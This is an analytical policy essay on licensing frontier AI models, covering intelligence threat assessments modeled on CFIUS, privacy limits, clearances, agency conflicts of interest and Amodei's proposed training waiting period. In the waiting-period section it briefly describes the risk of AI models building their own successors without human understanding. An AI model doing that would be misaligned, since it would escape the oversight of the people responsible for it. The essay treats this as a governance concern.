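CFIUS received 347 filings in 2025. Nobody knows how many applications an AI licensing office would receive, but Google's recent pace gives an idea of the upper end. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted it as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. Six developers releasing models at that rate, about 30 a year each, would submit about 180 applications a year, or about half the number of CFIUS filings. If they each released six models a year, they would submit 36, about a tenth.

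The amount of work depends on the design. The estimates below are based on guesses. They assume that a full assessment takes 12 analyst-weeks, a short update takes two, and the standing assessment, issued twice a year, takes 60 each time. They also assume that an analyst works 45 weeks a year and that one model in six gets a full assessment in the mixed design.

| Design | 36 releases a year | 180 releases a year |
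|---|---|---|
| Full assessment of every model | 432 analyst-weeks (10 analysts) | 2,160 analyst-weeks (48 analysts) |
| Standing assessment with updates | 192 (4) | 480 (11) |
| Mixed | 252 (6) | 780 (17) |

GAO counted only 91 people working on CFIUS cases across the member agencies in 2016, so 48 analysts for AI alone would be a lot, especially after the cuts at ODNI. The mixed design looks manageable even at Google's pace. Its upper figure is probably too high, because a company that releases a model every two weeks is mostly making small improvements that would not trigger a full assessment. But few people understand both AI and, say, nerve agents, and the licensing office would have to compete with the AI companies to hire them.

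The DNI could save more work by reusing assessments, but CFIUS's 12-month rule would be a poor guide. The rule depends on earlier analyses of the foreign parties, and an application from Google has no foreign parties. If Congress simply replaced "foreign person" with "developer", the DNI could write one full assessment of Google's first model that autumn, then send only summaries for the other three and for anything else Google released over the following year.

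Reusing a developer's earlier assessment would be reasonable for theft, since the spies who want one Google model probably want the next one too, but it would be a mistake for misuse. Gemini 4 Carbon, released in late October, scored nine points above its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index. The index measures general ability, so the jump doesn't prove that Carbon is more dangerous, but a group that the earlier model could not help might find the later one very useful. Reuse would also mean that a small newcomer like Larkfield got a full assessment for a modest model while Google got a summary for a much stronger one. It would be better to let the DNI reuse the part on theft for a year, and the part on misuse only until testers find a new dangerous ability.

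### Intelligence about Americans

American intelligence agencies have fairly wide freedom to investigate a foreign buyer, but Larkfield and many of its customers are American companies. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, lets the agencies collect, keep and share information about "United States persons" only for certain purposes and under rules approved by the Attorney General. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and most American companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also generally requires the government to get a court order before targeting an American's communications to gather intelligence. The CIA has no police powers.

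These limits would leave gaps in the assessment. If a student in Ohio with no foreign connections planned to use Tarn to poison a reservoir, the CIA and the NSA would probably have no file on the student, and should not have one. The FBI might, because it investigates crimes as well as foreign spies. The simplest solution is to limit the DNI's assessment to foreign threats and have the Justice Department send the licensing office a separate report on domestic crime, under the rules that already govern criminal investigations.

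Larkfield itself would be easier to check, because Executive Order 12333 allows agencies to collect information with the consent of the person concerned. The application form could include the company's consent to a check of its ownership and security. The company would not be very free to refuse, since it needs the license, so Congress should limit the consent that the form can require. Larkfield also cannot consent on behalf of its engineers or users.

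A presidential memorandum on a cyber threat center under the DNI shows how to write such limits down. It required agencies to give the center all their intelligence on foreign cyber threats, as far as law and policy allowed. The center had to protect privacy and follow Executive Order 12333 when it kept or shared that intelligence.

Intelligence agencies would be most tempted to seek the developers' own records, because people tell AI models a great deal. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving developers a way to tell a designated agency about attempts to copy their models. A report about thousands of fraudulent accounts run from abroad raises few privacy problems. But if developers had to give intelligence agencies their American users' conversations to get a license, the license would become a tool for domestic surveillance. Congress should prohibit this in the licensing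 law. Developers could report what a group of accounts tried to do without naming Americans, except in an emergency.

### Secrecy and silence

Most people who work at AI developers probably lack security clearances, although there is no public count. Many are foreign citizens, who generally can't get one. Employees without clearances could not read the assessment, even though some of them would know better than any analyst whether Tarn's safeguards could stop the attack it describes.

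Few of them would need to read it. The analysts could write the technical questions at a lower classification, or without any secrets, as the office did when it asked Larkfield about its weights. A larger developer could have a few cleared staff to handle the rest. The licensing office also needs cleared technical staff, and the government hires them slowly. In the same comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Joe O'Brien proposes a reserve of experts who already hold clearances and whom the government could call up in an emergency. That would work better for an occasional, especially alarming application than for 180 applications a year.

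Outside assessors could also help. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), suggests that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models independently. These centers have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would judge. But they depend for their contracts on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of OpenAI or Google than of the government.

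Officials might also mistake missing intelligence for a sign of safety, as they could have with DP World's low rating. The rule that gaps go on the first page is meant to prevent this, because an official with ten days to decide may not read much further. The rule takes little effort to follow and would probably prevent the worst misreadings, though it can't cover gaps that the analysts haven't noticed.

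### Adviser, judge or policymaker

The NSA director currently has more power over AI models than any other intelligence official, and decides under Executive Order 14409 which models count as covered frontier models. Ropes & Gray (2026) observes that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body. A developer can refuse to hand over a model but, as Breaking Defense (2026) reports, can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complains in the same article that the decision rests on "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Liu adds that the director both sets and applies the standard, with nobody outside to catch errors.

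The arrangement is fast, and no information gets lost between an analyst and a committee, because the person who decides leads the agency that understands the tests. These advantages may justify the loss of independence when the only question is whether a model is good at hacking, but they would not justify it for a license, because that decision also depends on what hospitals would lose if they could not use the model.

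The NSA is also a customer. Under NSPM-11, agencies are to make the best frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. Bearman wants the government to use new models for defense during the 30 days before release. This is sensible because officials could repair their own systems first. But an agency that finds a model useful might want to keep it from everyone else for longer, or might be too lenient with the company that supplies it. This bias would be hard to correct for because its direction is hard to predict.

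In the 2018 act, Congress told CFIUS to set up procedures for members with a conflict of interest to step aside. The NSA can hardly step aside from testing a model's hacking ability, because too few other people can do it. It could run the tests, describe its own interest in the model in a separate letter, and leave the assessment to the DNI and the decision to the licensing office. This would only partly separate the assessment from that interest, because the DNI also wants the intelligence agencies to have good tools.

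Because the DNI would have no vote, the licensing office could skim the assessment and approve the release of a model that its political superiors liked. To make this harder, the law could require the office to respond to the assessment in writing. For each serious threat, the office would name either the license condition that addresses it or the reason for accepting the risk. The intelligence committees would receive both the assessment and the response. Officials could still disagree with the DNI, but there would be a record that they had been warned.

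Giving the DNI a vote would make the advice harder to ignore, but it would create the same temptation to slant the analysis as at CFIUS. The evidence in a case like Tarn's may be thin enough for an honest analyst to defend either 10 percent or 40 percent, so nobody could prove that the analysis was slanted.

A DNI who also leads policy work has the same problem on a larger scale. Jay Clayton, the current DNI, heads the administration's AI task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump said the task force would consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Somebody should weigh those interests, but preferably not the official responsible for the threat assessments. In *The national intelligence chief steering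 AI*, Gold (2026) writes that Clayton has had mostly good reviews in Washington and that the task force is concentrating on how to use current law. No public evidence suggests that Clayton has pressed analysts for a particular answer.

The conflict may be brief, since the task force is due to report around February 2027. If the role became permanent, Clayton's deputy could sign the threat assessments instead. But the deputy would still work for Clayton, so this is clearly worse than having someone else lead the policy work. Of the three roles, the adviser without a vote fits a license best, as long as the office has to respond to the advice.

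### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a delay that could give intelligence agencies more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law on frontier AI that would limit how fast companies use AI to build better AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

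The wait covers the period in which the model exists but only the company can use it. It would not delay a public release, so it is not a license. Spies can steal the model during this period, even though outsiders can't misuse it yet. If the DNI learned of a new model at the start of a 60-day wait, the DNI would have twice as long to investigate attempted thefts as in a 30-day review, and could finish the full assessment before the company applied for a license.

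The agency with power to extend the wait would also want to hear from the DNI, whose evidence might support either a longer or a shorter wait. If a foreign intelligence service is close to stealing the weights, a longer wait would give the company time to secure them. If a Chinese developer is only weeks behind, people who share Amodei's view that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first would have reason to want a shorter one. Intelligence agencies can supply both facts, but neither is enough to decide how long the wait should be. The wait is mainly meant to stop AI models from building their own successors without human understanding, and the best evidence on that is inside the company.

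The wait would delay AI progress only a little, according to a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), who works there, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Because both estimates come from the same forecasting model, their rough agreement adds little evidence.

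Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. A threat assessment would not make those judgments less contested, and part of it would have to stay secret. But a developer could at least see what it was arguing against if it received an unclassified summary and a written answer from the licensing office.

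Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. That would give the DNI enough time for a short update but not for a full assessment. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. A company in that position has to guess who might try to steal its weights, even though an intelligence agency may already know.
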